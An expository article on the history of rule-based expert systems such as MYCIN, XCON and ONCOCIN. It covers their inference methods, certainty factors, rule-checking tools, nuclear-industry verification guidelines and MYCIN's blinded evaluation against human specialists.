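# Validation, maintenance and user trust in rule-based expert systems for operational decisions

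## How a rule-based expert system reached and explained its advice

A rule-based expert system is a program that gives advice on a specialised problem by applying if-then rules obtained from experts. Researchers built the first influential ones in the 1970s, and by the mid-1980s companies and public agencies were trying them on everyday decisions. MYCIN, written at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections. XCON worked out how to fit together the parts of computers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation. WILLARD, from the mid-1980s, forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States. MYCIN is the best documented of them, and its documentation includes individual rules and a complete transcript.

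### The parts, and where the rules came from

A rule-based expert system has a knowledge base, which holds the rules and facts about the subject, and an inference engine, which selects rules, applies them to a case and chains their conclusions. Other routines ask the user questions and explain the reasoning on request. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives a typical rule from MYCIN: if an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and grows in air, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN originally had 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978.

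Because the engine contains no medical knowledge, a team can in principle replace the infection rules with others. Stanford researchers did this with a version of the engine named EMYCIN. *Experience Using EMYCIN*, by Bennett and Engelmore, describes two dissimilar systems built with it after interviews with an expert. One of them helps engineers choose a method of structural analysis. The paper calls getting knowledge into the program a "crucial bottleneck".

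The knowledge engineers who did this work could not get the rules simply by asking for them. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, an account by the program's developers, records that the collaborating physicians were not used to analysing their own reasoning, and that asking them to tell everything they knew was useless. The developers succeeded by going through specific difficult cases and pressing the physicians to justify each question and decision until they stated single facts that would fit into a rule. The physicians then read and criticised the rules and watched what happened when several of them chained together.

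XCON's rules came partly from books. In *R1* (the program's other name), McDermott (1980) described being tutored for five or six days, reading two manuals repeatedly, and writing a first version that could handle only the simplest orders correctly. For the next four months he asked experts in the task to find mistakes in the output. When they found one, he looked for the rule responsible and asked what was wrong with its conditions. He then either changed the rule or split it into two, for situations that the old one had lumped together.

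Both methods made the knowledge base depend on the cases that happened to come up. If nobody mentioned a certain kind of patient or an unusual order, the program had no rule for it and gave no indication that one was missing.

### Backward and forward chaining

MYCIN mainly chained backward. The engine began with a conclusion that it needed, looked for rules that could supply it, and treated the conditions of those rules as new things to find out. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, printed a short chain of this kind:

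1. The goal is the identity of an organism from a blood culture. One rule can supply it if the program knows the organism's category.
2. The category therefore becomes a goal. Another rule concludes that the category is Enterobacteriaceae if the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen, and not acquired in hospital.
3. The first three conditions already hold. No rule can settle the fourth, so the program prints a question: is this a hospital-acquired infection?

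The system uses the answer to work back up the chain of rules. If the infection began outside the hospital, the rule about category succeeds, and the system can then continue with the rule about identity.

A whole consultation was one large chain of this sort. The engine started from a single goal rule, which was roughly "if an organism requires therapy, choose one". Every question it asked the user arose from trying to apply that rule, except for a few standard opening questions that the developers added because physicians disliked being asked for details before the basics. Shortliffe had the engine ask for laboratory data before trying any rules, since it would be silly to deduce the name of an organism that the laboratory had already reported. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism was only a contaminant, the engine tried the rules first and asked the physician only if they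 failed.

Forward chaining starts from the data. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* gives a simple example in which a program has the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", and the fact A, so it concludes B and then C. XCON worked this way. It started with the customer's order, a list of components, and repeatedly found the rules whose conditions matched the current state of the partial configuration and carried out one of them. For example, if a disk drive with two ports had no controller and two suitable controllers were free, one rule assigned the drive to both. The final output was a set of diagrams for the technician who would assemble the machine. Except when placing certain modules in sequence, the knowledge available at each step was enough to choose an acceptable next step, so the program rarely had to undo its work.

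The choice between forward and goal-directed reasoning depended a good deal on where the facts came from. An order form supplies all the facts at the start, but a physician has to enter a patient's facts from the chart and from memory. MYCIN's developers did not want to teach physicians a special language for this, and a goal-directed program could request the relevant facts one at a time and accept one-word answers. MYCIN still had a few forward rules. Once the user had named an organism, a forward rule filled in its staining and shape, which followed by definition, so that the program did not ask about them.

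### Certainty factors

According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, MYCIN's specialists seldom spoke with certainty and used phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to". The developers represented these as numbers called certainty factors, which run from -1 (the evidence has effectively disproved a statement) through 0 (there is no evidence, or it is evenly balanced) to 1 (the statement is known to be true). The specialist gave each rule a factor, and users could also attach one to an answer, as a whole number out of ten.

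When a rule applied, the engine took the certainty of the weakest condition in the premise and multiplied it by the rule's own factor:

contribution = (lowest certainty among the conditions) × (certainty factor of the rule)

When two rules both supported the same conclusion, with contributions x and y, the engine combined them:

combined support = x + y(1 - x)

Suppose two rules support the same conclusion. The first has a factor of 0.6 and its conditions are certain, so it contributes 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The second has a factor of 0.8 and two conditions, one certain and the other held at 0.5, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Together they give 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 - 0.6) = 0.76, because the second rule adds four-tenths of the difference between 0.6 and full certainty. Taking the rules in the other order gives the same result, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76, which suited a program whose rules were in no particular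 order.

Support adds up quickly under this formula, so five rules that each contribute 0.4 bring a conclusion to about 0.92. That may be fair if the rules draw on separate pieces of evidence, but if they all restate one observation, the program has counted it five times. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later made the independence assumption explicit. Under any probabilistic reading, passing certainty along a chain of rules as intended requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of one another, given the hypothesis. The paper also showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them.

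Conflicting evidence caused trouble of its own. At first the program totalled the support and the opposition separately and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and then a single contrary rule at 0.8 would cut it to 0.199. This was just below 0.2, the level under which the engine treated a conclusion as unknown. From about 1977 the developers used a gentler formula when x and y had opposite signs:

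combined value = (x + y) / (1 - min(|x|, |y|))

The same evidence then gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.995.

Most of the factors combined how likely something was with how bad it would be to miss it, so 0.76 should not be read as a 76 per cent chance. For example, the rule that suggested *Pseudomonas* in burned patients left out several other organisms that also infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics. Factors that combine likelihood and severity cannot be checked against how often an event occurred, as a forecaster's probabilities can.

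### One consultation, with WHY and HOW

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a June 1978 session about a 34-year-old man whom Stanford physicians had treated without MYCIN. The laboratory was culturing his spinal fluid and had seen no organism on the smear. The user reported that the patient had headache or similar symptoms and abnormal neurological signs, and the program recorded the case as meningitis. The program's next questions covered his chest X-ray, rashes, risk factors for tuberculosis, blood counts and past surgery.

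Question 35 was whether the patient had caught the meningitis in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY. The program printed the rule it was trying to apply, with the five conditions that already held (including that the infection was bacterial and that the patient was more than ten days old) and the one still open. Under this rule, if the infection came from the hospital, there was evidence for *E. coli* (.75) and, at other strengths, for three more kinds of bacteria. The user then typed HOW and the number of the condition about bacterial infection, and the program listed seven rules with the strength of evidence beside each. When the user typed HOW for the patient's age, the program displayed the user's earlier answer to question 2, which was 34 years.

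The user then answered yes. The program later reported that this rule had supported *E. coli* at .74. This figure fits if the weakest condition was the bacterial one, at .98 (the last in the list of seven), since .98 × .75 = .735.

At question 39, on burns, the user typed WHY twice. The first reply gave the rule linking burns to *Pseudomonas*. The second gave the goal rule one level up, which was to find possible organisms in order to choose a treatment. After the user confirmed the burns, the program listed four organisms that treatment should cover, all on clinical evidence alone. It then prompted for the patient's allergies, kidney function and weight, and recommended ampicillin with gentamicin, in doses calculated for 70 kilograms. The user could also exclude a drug and see the next choice. Without ampicillin, the program offered gentamicin and penicillin, and rated the two plans equivalent.

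WHY and HOW were simple to implement. Scott and colleagues explained that during a session the program kept a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each and whether they had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree from the current question, HOW moved down it, and templates turned the stored rules into English. The explanations were therefore an accurate record of which rules the program had used. The early version could not explain its choice of drugs this way, because the developers had written that part as ordinary program code rather than as rules.

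The trace also contained no medical knowledge beyond the rules themselves. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found this when he tried to teach students from MYCIN's knowledge base. One of his examples is the rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but it states neither fact. A physician whose young patient had a dangerous infection and few other options would want to know that the rule was there to protect teeth, but MYCIN could only repeat the rule. Some rules carried a short justification written by their author, which the user could print, but the engine did not reason with this text.

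The program also could not justify the order of its questions. Clancey traced this to the engine, which tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which someone had entered them. A user who assumed the order reflected a diagnostic strategy would often have been wrong.

### Five words to keep apart

Verification means checking that a system is consistent and meets its specification. Shortliffe described four rules that infer B from A, C from B, D from C, and A from D. The engine would loop through these rules forever, so he made it ignore any rule whose conditions depended on a conclusion it was already deriving. Someone can find such a loop and test the fix without knowing any medicine.

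Validation means checking that the advice is good enough for its intended use. Specialists validate MYCIN when they read its recommendation for a patient and judge whether they would accept it. A knowledge base can pass verification but fail validation, because rules that are consistent with one another can still lead to the wrong drug.

Maintenance means keeping the rules correct as the world changes. MYCIN's drug rules contained figures from Stanford's own microbiology laboratory, such as a .96 chance that a *Pseudomonas* sample would be sensitive to gentamicin. These figures must be revised when bacteria become resistant or when the system is used at another hospital, where the bacteria are different. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* lists a knowledge base that would change over time among the constraints on the design from the start.

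Trust is the user's belief that the advice will be good, and reliance is acting on that advice. A physician who thinks highly of the program but has no time to answer forty questions trusts it without relying on it. A tired colleague with little trust in the program may still accept its recommendation because it is there on the screen. Reliance is appropriate when the user follows good advice and rejects bad advice. MYCIN's developers had this in mind when they required the program to explain enough of its reasoning for the physician to decide whether to follow its recommendation.

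A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, measures something, computes a correction and applies it with no person in between. Its designers have to worry about faulty sensors, delay, and corrections that overshoot and make the process swing, and an error acts on the process at once. The user of an expert system, by contrast, supplies many of the facts and has to interpret the system's questions. MYCIN's questions could include whether an earlier dose had been "adequate", for instance, and its developers conceded that they could not guarantee that the user and the author of the rule meant the same thing by the word. The user then decides what to do with the answer, so excellent advice may go unused and poor advice may do little harm because the user recognises it as poor. A test of the program alone therefore cannot show how patients or power plants will fare once people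 use it. The user is a safeguard only to the extent that he or she can tell when the advice is wrong, and people tend to consult an adviser about the cases they are least sure about.

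## Inspection of the rules: consistency, completeness and sensitivity

A developer can find some errors in a knowledge base by reading the rules, without running a case or asking anyone to judge the advice. Comparing rules by hand soon becomes impractical as their number grows, since MYCIN's 500 rules already form 124,750 pairs. In the early 1980s, researchers therefore began writing programs to compare them.

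### Faults that show in the rules themselves

Suppose an adviser for a cooling pump has these seven rules (the example is invented):

1. If the bearing is hot and the pump is noisy, stop the pump.
2. If the pump is noisy and the bearing is hot, stop the pump.
3. If the bearing is hot, stop the pump.
4. If the bearing is hot and the pump is noisy, keep the pump running.
5. If the seal is worn, the pump is leaking.
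6. If the pump is leaking, the seal is worn.
7. If the vibration is extreme, call the manufacturer.

Rules 1 and 2 are redundant because they succeed in the same situation and have the same result. Rule 3 subsumes rule 1 because it reaches the same result with fewer conditions, so it succeeds whenever rule 1 does. Rule 4 conflicts with all three, so an operator with a hot, noisy pump would get advice both to stop it and to keep it running.

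Rules 5 and 6 each look reasonable alone, but together they form a circular chain, like the loop that Shortliffe had to guard against in MYCIN. Rule 7 can never reach its conclusion if the question about vibration accepts only "low", "medium" or "high". The program will then never recommend calling the manufacturer, though anyone reading the rule would think it could. No rule covers a noisy pump with a cool bearing.

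Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), pointed out that among conflict, redundancy and subsumption, only conflict is sure to be an error. If the engine stops at the first rule that succeeds, a duplicate rule does no harm until someone edits one copy and forgets the other. In a system with certainty factors, a duplicate counts the same evidence twice. Subsumption can also count evidence twice, but the expert may have intended this, writing the stricter rule to add a little weight to the looser one.

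### The table-based checker for ONCOCIN

Suwa and colleagues wrote their checker for ONCOCIN, a program that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic about patients on experimental treatment protocols. A protocol specifies which drugs a patient receives at each visit and when to change the dose. ONCOCIN's rules were easier to check than MYCIN's because they used no certainty factors and each rule named the context in which it applied, such as one drug within one combination of drugs.

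The checker worked in four steps:

1. It divided the rules into sets, so that all the rules in a set drew conclusions about the same quantity in the same context.
2. For each set, it collected every condition that any of the rules used.
3. It made a table with a row for each possible combination of values of those conditions, and entered the rules that would succeed in each row.
4. It marked conflicts, redundancy and subsumption, proposed a missing rule for each empty row, and displayed the table to the developer.

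The paper's main example is a set of seven rules for the reduced dose of cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, within a combination called CVP. The developer had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether this had caused any problems. The rules used three conditions with two values each, so a table of all the combinations has eight rows.

| Blood counts | Treatment cycle | First cycle after significant radiation? | Rules that apply | Finding |
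|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | Yes | 80, 76 (default) | None |
| Low | First | Yes | 667, 67 | Redundant |
| Normal | First | No | 76 (default) | None |
| Low | First | No | None | Missing |
| Normal | Later | Yes | 82, 76 (default) | None |
| Low | Later | Yes | 600, 69 | Conflict |
| Normal | Later | No | 76 (default) | None |
| Low | Later | No | None | Missing |

Rule 76 overlaps with rules 80 and 82 but does not conflict with them, because it is a default rule, which the engine tries only when the ordinary rules have failed. Rules 600 and 69 do conflict, because rule 69 lowers the dose in response to the blood counts, while rule 600 gives the same patients the dose that rule 82 gives to patients with normal counts. ONCOCIN tried no further rules once one had supplied a value, so the patient's dose would have depended on which rule the engine reached first.

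The last empty row describes a patient some way into treatment whose blood counts have fallen, which is unlikely to have been rare in a chemotherapy clinic. The program could print the missing rule for an empty row in English, leaving the dose blank for the expert to supply.

The team ran the checker periodically while building ONCOCIN's knowledge base. It found rules that the oncology expert had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, which generally arose because someone had given a rule the wrong context and so put it in the wrong table. One proposed rule described a combination that made no sense, and when the team discussed why, it realised that several yes-or-no items were alternative values of a single item. Engineers and oncologists both found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules. However, Suwa and colleagues were reporting on their own tool, and they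 gave no counts of the faults it found or missed.

The tables also depend on what the rules already mention. No cytoxan rule named any cycle except the first, so the checker made one row for the first cycle and one for all the others. If the protocol had called for a different dose at the sixth cycle and nobody had written a rule for it, the table would have had no row for that cycle and would have looked complete. Similarly, a condition that no rule uses gets no column. TEIRESIAS, an earlier tool for MYCIN, partly addressed this problem by comparing each new rule with the conditions that existing rules used for the same kind of conclusion and suggesting clauses the author might have left out.

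The method suits rules that are certain. MYCIN could hold two values of the same item with different degrees of certainty, so a patient could belong partly to several rows at once, and the rules for more than one row could succeed.

### Checkers that followed whole chains

The ONCOCIN checker took one table at a time, so it could not find a circular chain of rules that ran through several tables. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) described a program called CHECK that could. They built it for the expert-system software used at Lockheed, the aerospace company, and it handled both goal-driven and data-driven rules. CHECK charted which rules depended on which, and looked for circular chains, unreachable conclusions and conditions that led to a dead end. It also listed values that a question allowed but no rule used, and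 values that a rule used but no question allowed, like "extreme" in rule 7 above. A spelling mistake can cause the second fault.

A later checker, COVER, looked for similar faults under four headings: redundancy, conflict, circularity and deficiency (valid inputs for which no rule applies). Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, called the things such a tool finds "anomalies" and treated them as symptoms of probable errors, which somebody still has to examine. They ran COVER on four systems that other organisations had built for real use. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, later summarised the results:

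- A fault-diagnosis system from NASA and Lockheed had 10 anomalies among 170 rules or similar units.
- An adhesive-tape manufacturer's product adviser had 25 among 230.
- A health-planning system from the British health service had 66 among 405, and 40 of them were conflicts.
- A fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada had 17 among 1,060.

Preece reports genuine and potentially serious faults in each of the four systems. The largest system had the fewest anomalies for its size, so the number of rules is a poor guide to how many faults to expect.

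### Counting the combinations

A checker can count the combinations of conditions that no rule covers, but the count doesn't show which of them need a rule. Suppose the rules for a drug's dose use kidney function (normal, reduced or failed), pregnancy (yes or no) and the kind of patient (man, woman, boy or girl), which makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations. If the rules cover 16 of them, the checker lists eight as missing. Six of the eight are pregnant men and pregnant boys at the three levels of kidney function, and these need no rule. The other two might be pregnant girls with reduced or failed kidney function, which would be real gaps in the advice.

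Telling the six impossible cases from the two pregnant girls takes knowledge of the subject, and an expert in a hurry might dismiss the girls as impossible too. In a later version of their paper, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa and colleagues distinguished combinations that are impossible by definition, such as a pregnant male, from those that circumstances exclude, such as an alcoholic infant. They wanted the checker to ask the expert why an apparent gap was acceptable and to use the answer in later checks, but had not yet built this part.

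Testing every possible case instead is impractical for all but small systems. Forty yes-or-no questions allow 2^40 combinations of answers, or about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand cases a second, running them all would take about 35 years, and somebody would then have to judge the results. A test on a few hundred cases covers only a tiny fraction of these combinations.

Tables avoid the combinatorial explosion by taking a few conditions at a time. If the same forty questions feed 100 sets of rules, and each set uses five yes-or-no conditions, the checker needs only 100 × 32 = 3,200 rows. However, each row concerns a single conclusion, so a developer can approve all 3,200 without seeing what the rules together would advise for one patient.

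### How much the certainty factors mattered

None of these checks shows whether a certainty factor has the right value. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints 1976 emails in which MYCIN's developers argued about how much the exact values mattered. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, used factors as small as 0.05 and relied on them to add up. Clancey had found that changing a factor by up to 0.2 did not affect which rules succeeded, as long as the factor stayed above the 0.2 threshold. Yu's small factors worried him because they were below it. Yu replied that this insensitivity was "certainly" not true of the meningitis rules.

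In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper used ten meningitis cases to test how sensitive the results were to the exact values of the factors. They rounded every factor in the knowledge base to a coarser scale, reran the cases, and compared the organisms and drugs with the original results. On the five-step scale, for example, the only values left between 0 and 1 were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Equal steps between 0 and 1 | Cases (of ten) in which the organisms changed | Cases (of ten) in which the drugs changed too |
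|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The first two rows are a milder test than they look, because the ten-step and five-step scales leave 0.8 and 0.2 unchanged, and these were the most common factors in MYCIN apart from those of rules that concluded with certainty. The three-step scale raises 0.2 to 0.33 and lowers 0.8 to 0.67, yet nine of the ten patients would still have received the same drugs. The two-step scale turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.8 into 1, which in effect deletes the weak rules and treats the strong ones as certain. With this scale, nine lists of organisms changed, but seven patients would still have received the same treatment.

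The result also partly answers Yu, because the five-step scale cannot represent his distinctions between 0 and 0.2, yet using it did not change any patient's drugs.

The structure of the knowledge base explains much of this robustness. MYCIN's chains of inference were short, the conditions of a rule often held with full certainty, and a single rule frequently supplied the whole conclusion, so the program seldom had to multiply or combine certainty factors. The choice of drugs varied less than the list of organisms, probably because one drug works against many organisms. A program that had to name the organism would have looked much less robust in the same experiment.

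*The Problem of Evaluation*, another account from the MYCIN project, concludes that the details of the certainty factors mattered less than the content and structure of the rules. A team with limited time therefore has reason to look for missing conditions, wrong conclusions and absent rules before debating whether a factor should be 0.6 or 0.7. The experiment supports that advice only for small errors, because Clancey and Cooper rounded all the factors slightly and did not test a single gross mistake, such as 0.8 typed as -0.8. They also used only ten cases, all of one disease.

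### What developers did, and what the nuclear guidelines asked of them

Most developers seem to have made little use of such tools. Preece cites O'Leary's 1991 survey of people who built expert systems for business, in which inspection was the most common technique. Inspection usually meant asking an expert to proofread the knowledge base, and Preece thought it arguably the least reliable method.

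The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, paid the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to work out how to check expert systems for nuclear plants. The result was the multi-volume *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (1995). SAIC first interviewed developers by telephone, visited sites and searched the literature. It found that verification and validation were much less established for expert systems than for ordinary software. Teams that did any almost always waited until the whole system was finished, and then usually tested it on cases chosen without a systematic plan.

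The developers in O'Leary's survey mostly read the rules, while those in SAIC's mostly ran test cases. The two surveys covered different people and may have counted different things as checking, but neither suggests that automated checkers were in common use. NASA also commissioned a survey of practice, the *Expert system verification and validation survey, delivery 4*, with its planned Space Station in mind.

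Under the guidelines, a team first determined how stringent the checking had to be, what stage of development the system had reached, and which component to test next. The answers led to one of 16 packages. According to SAIC's manual, each package listed techniques in order of use, with advice on choosing reviewers and criteria for measuring the results. Step-by-step instructions covered 11 of the most important or least familiar techniques. Most of the methods also applied to conventional software, but the knowledge base was an exception. *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications*, an early notice of the work, had predicted that certifying the knowledge base would require new techniques.

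SAIC also ran an experiment on the inspectors, which was unusual for the field. It recruited 20 people from utilities, the Commission's training centre, a university and contractors, and gave them three days with two real nuclear systems in which the researchers had planted faults. One system tracked emergency procedures at a boiling-water reactor and the other assessed safety at a pressurised-water reactor. Everyone used four methods, which involved either tracing requirements to the rules or inspecting the rules directly, but only half had the output of an automated checker.

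Preece reports that groups with a checker found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, in 18 per cent less time and with half as many false alarms. Those who used VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, found 59 per cent of the planted faults. A second tool raised this to 69 per cent, but it did not exist as a working program. SAIC had simulated its output using extra engineering information about the systems. Trained people using the best working checker in the study therefore still missed about four faults in ten.

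### Rules that are consistently wrong

A knowledge base that passes every check described here has been verified but not yet validated. The checker compares rules only with one another, so it cannot detect an error when the rules are consistent. For example, if the developer deletes rule 69 from the cytoxan table, the conflict with rule 600 disappears. If rule 69 was the correct one, ONCOCIN would now recommend the full dose for patients with low blood counts, and the checker would find nothing wrong with that row.

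Defenders of inspection accept this but reply that testing also misses faults, because a test finds a fault only if a case triggers it. Without inspection, the missing cytoxan rules would have stayed hidden until a patient whose case required them appeared in the test set or in the clinic.

Few studies have compared rule checking with testing, and in one of them testing clearly did better. Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai, at the University of Minnesota, planted faults in a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing and tried several methods of finding them. A simple checker found 38 per cent of the faults introduced at the specification stage, 27 per cent of those introduced in design and 19 per cent of those introduced in programming. Test cases based on what the system was supposed to do found 75, 92 and 62 per cent. Preece, who had his own checker to defend, objected, fairly it seems, that the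 system was small enough to test exhaustively, which real systems seldom are, and that the Minnesota checker could only compare rules in pairs.

Preece, Talbot and Vignollet then ran three tools on three versions of a real aerospace system with 207 rules, each version containing its own set of planted faults. In every version, a checker for redundancy and conflict found at least 35 per cent of the faults, while a checker for missing rules and a program that generated test cases each found at least 27 per cent. Together the three found at least 61 per cent, and fewer than 29 per cent of the detected faults were found by more than one tool. This is the best support for the defenders' reply, because without any one of the tools some faults would have been missed. The study cannot settle which approach is stronger, however, because the researchers saved computing time by letting the generated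 cases exercise at most 46 per cent of the rules, and Preece conceded that three altered versions were too few for statistical confidence.

Experiments with planted faults are also limited because the experimenter introduces the faults into a knowledge base that he or she assumes is correct. If the expert was wrong about the drug, that error is already in the original, and none of these studies would have counted it as a fault.

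## Blinded comparison with human experts

Finding a rule that is consistently wrong takes someone who knows the subject. By 1973 MYCIN's developers had run about a hundred cases of bacteraemia (bacteria in the bloodstream) through the program, correcting the rules as they found problems, and its advice increasingly impressed the physicians on the project. *The Problem of Evaluation* recounts that the team worried that anecdotes and praise would not be enough. The team then carried out three formal evaluations. The judges were blinded only in the last one, meaning that they did not know whose advice they were judging.

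### Two evaluations with approval near 75 per cent

Shortliffe designed the first evaluation for his 1974 dissertation. Five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients. Each ran the first patient through the program in person and read printouts for the other 14. They answered questions inserted in the printouts about whether the patient needed treatment, which of the organisms found were significant, what those organisms were, and whether the drugs were right. Their approval rate was just under 75 per cent.

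The team found this disappointing, since it wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90 per cent of cases before anyone used MYCIN on patients. However, the team did not know what a human specialist would have scored. The judges complained that they could not form an impression of a patient from a list of the program's questions. They also knew they were judging a computer, and seemed to be stricter with it than they would have been with a colleague. Critics pointed out that all five judges worked where the program was developed, and that prescribing habits and bacterial resistance vary by region.

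The second evaluation, in the mid-1970s, dealt with some of these complaints. Five of its ten judges came from other medical centres. They all received a small fee and copies of 15 patients' charts, up to the point where someone had to choose a treatment. Even so, some took more than a year to return the forms. The team had improved the bacteraemia rules considerably since the first study, but approval was again about 75 per cent. The judges still knew that the advice came from a computer, and one objected that it had no "adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

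The study's abstract gives a much higher figure, 90.9 per cent, by the standards of the Stanford experts. This is compatible with the 75 per cent if the outside judges were much less satisfied. If both figures were simple averages over equal groups of judges, the five outsiders would have approved only about 59 per cent of the advice. This estimate is rough at best, because the 75 per cent seems to be the share of cases in which a majority approved. Still, MYCIN's rules came from Stanford physicians, so Stanford judges very likely found them more congenial than outsiders did. The 90.9 per cent alone is therefore a measure of how well MYCIN had absorbed local practice.

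Neither evaluation could show whether 75 per cent was a poor score, because the judges had not rated any human specialist's advice on the same patients.

### The blinded meningitis study

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) filled this gap by comparing MYCIN's prescriptions with those of human prescribers without revealing which were the program's. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten hard-to-diagnose patients from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The selection had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases. In six of the ten cases, the laboratory had seen no organism in the spinal fluid, so a prescriber had to choose drugs from the clinical picture.

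The researchers ran MYCIN on a written summary of each patient's history, examination and laboratory results before treatment. They gave the same summaries to five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a fellow training in the specialty, a resident and a medical student, none of whom had worked on MYCIN. These eight could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment the county hospital had given was the tenth set of prescriptions.

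Eight specialists from outside Stanford, all of whom had published on the treatment of meningitis, then judged the ten prescriptions for each patient. The prescriptions arrived in random order and in a standard format, and the judges did not know that one prescriber was a program. The researchers asked them to write down their own choice of treatment first, then mark each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each judge rated ten prescribers on ten patients, for a total of 800 ratings. The table counts the first two marks as acceptable.

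| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Patients for whom most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Patients whose treatable organism the drugs missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
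| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5 per cent. They were strong competition, since three of them would have qualified for the national panel of judges. The result also made the earlier 75 per cent look better, although that figure concerned another disease, because it showed that good specialists could fall well short of 90 per cent when other specialists judged them.

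The study does not show that MYCIN was better than the faculty. Its lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the prescribers (p < 0.01), but they tested all ten together, from the student with 24 ratings to MYCIN with 52. The test's degrees of freedom (9 and 70) suggest that it also treated each judge's total over the ten patients as a single observation. Such a test allows for the chance that other judges would have rated the prescriptions differently, but not for the chance that MYCIN would have done less well on ten other patients. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation, and explained that each judge already had to review ten complicated patients and 100 prescriptions.

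MYCIN's recommendations fell short of majority approval for three patients, and each time it had recommended penicillin alone. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, four judges also chose penicillin, while the other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. A tie did not count as a majority. For the other two patients, one with a group B streptococcus and one with *Listeria*, most judges wanted two drugs.

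Seven of the 100 prescriptions would have missed a treatable organism. Five of these were for a patient with tuberculous meningitis, who would have received ordinary antibiotics or nothing. Neither MYCIN nor the county hospital's own doctors missed a treatable organism, and a majority of judges accepted the doctors' treatment for as many patients as MYCIN's. But the doctors gave two or three drugs to eight of the ten patients, when one drug or none would have been enough for six of those eight. MYCIN achieved the same cover with fewer drugs, which matters because antibiotics have toxic effects and can encourage further infections. This result is better evidence of MYCIN's quality than its two-rating lead.

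### How far the judges agreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, re-examined the 800 ratings to see how reliable they were. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports his analysis. He found 15 ratings in which judges had rejected a prescription identical to their own and 22 in which they had rated identical prescriptions for the same patient differently, together 4.6 per cent of the total. The judges seem to have been considering the doses, which the instructions had told them to ignore when rating the choice of drugs.

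Disagreement between judges was a much larger problem. Letsinger counted how often each pair of judges both accepted or both rejected a prescription. The average was 0.591, so two experts disagreed about four times in ten. The judges accepted 53.5 per cent of all prescriptions, and two people accepting that share at random would agree about half the time, only nine percentage points less often than the experts did. The judges reached no two-thirds majority either way on 53 of the 100 prescriptions.

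Letsinger looked for a pattern that would explain the disagreement. It was spread fairly evenly over patients and prescribers, so he could not remove it by setting aside a few odd ones. Some judges were more lenient than others, but this did not explain who disagreed with whom (the rank correlation was 0.035). A few judges formed loose groups that might have reflected schools of thought, but the groups were too weak to explain much of the disagreement.

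Disagreement of this kind pushes all the scores towards the middle. If the judges had split evenly on every treatment, each prescriber would have received about 40 acceptable ratings out of 80, however good or bad the advice. The study could still separate the student from the leading specialists, but it had little power to separate one good specialist from another. The finding that MYCIN was comparable to the faculty therefore partly reflects this low power. The judges also had fewer different treatments to rate than the number of prescribers suggests. When Letsinger merged those that were the same for practical purposes, the ten prescribers had produced an average of only 4.2 treatments per patient.

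He then scored the judges. If a judge's own recommendation matched one of the ten prescriptions, it could be scored using the other seven judges' ratings of that prescription. By this measure the judges averaged 0.699. Four of the eight outside judges scored higher than MYCIN, the top-ranked prescriber, which had outscored the Stanford faculty. The other four were spread between the first-ranked and eighth-ranked prescribers.

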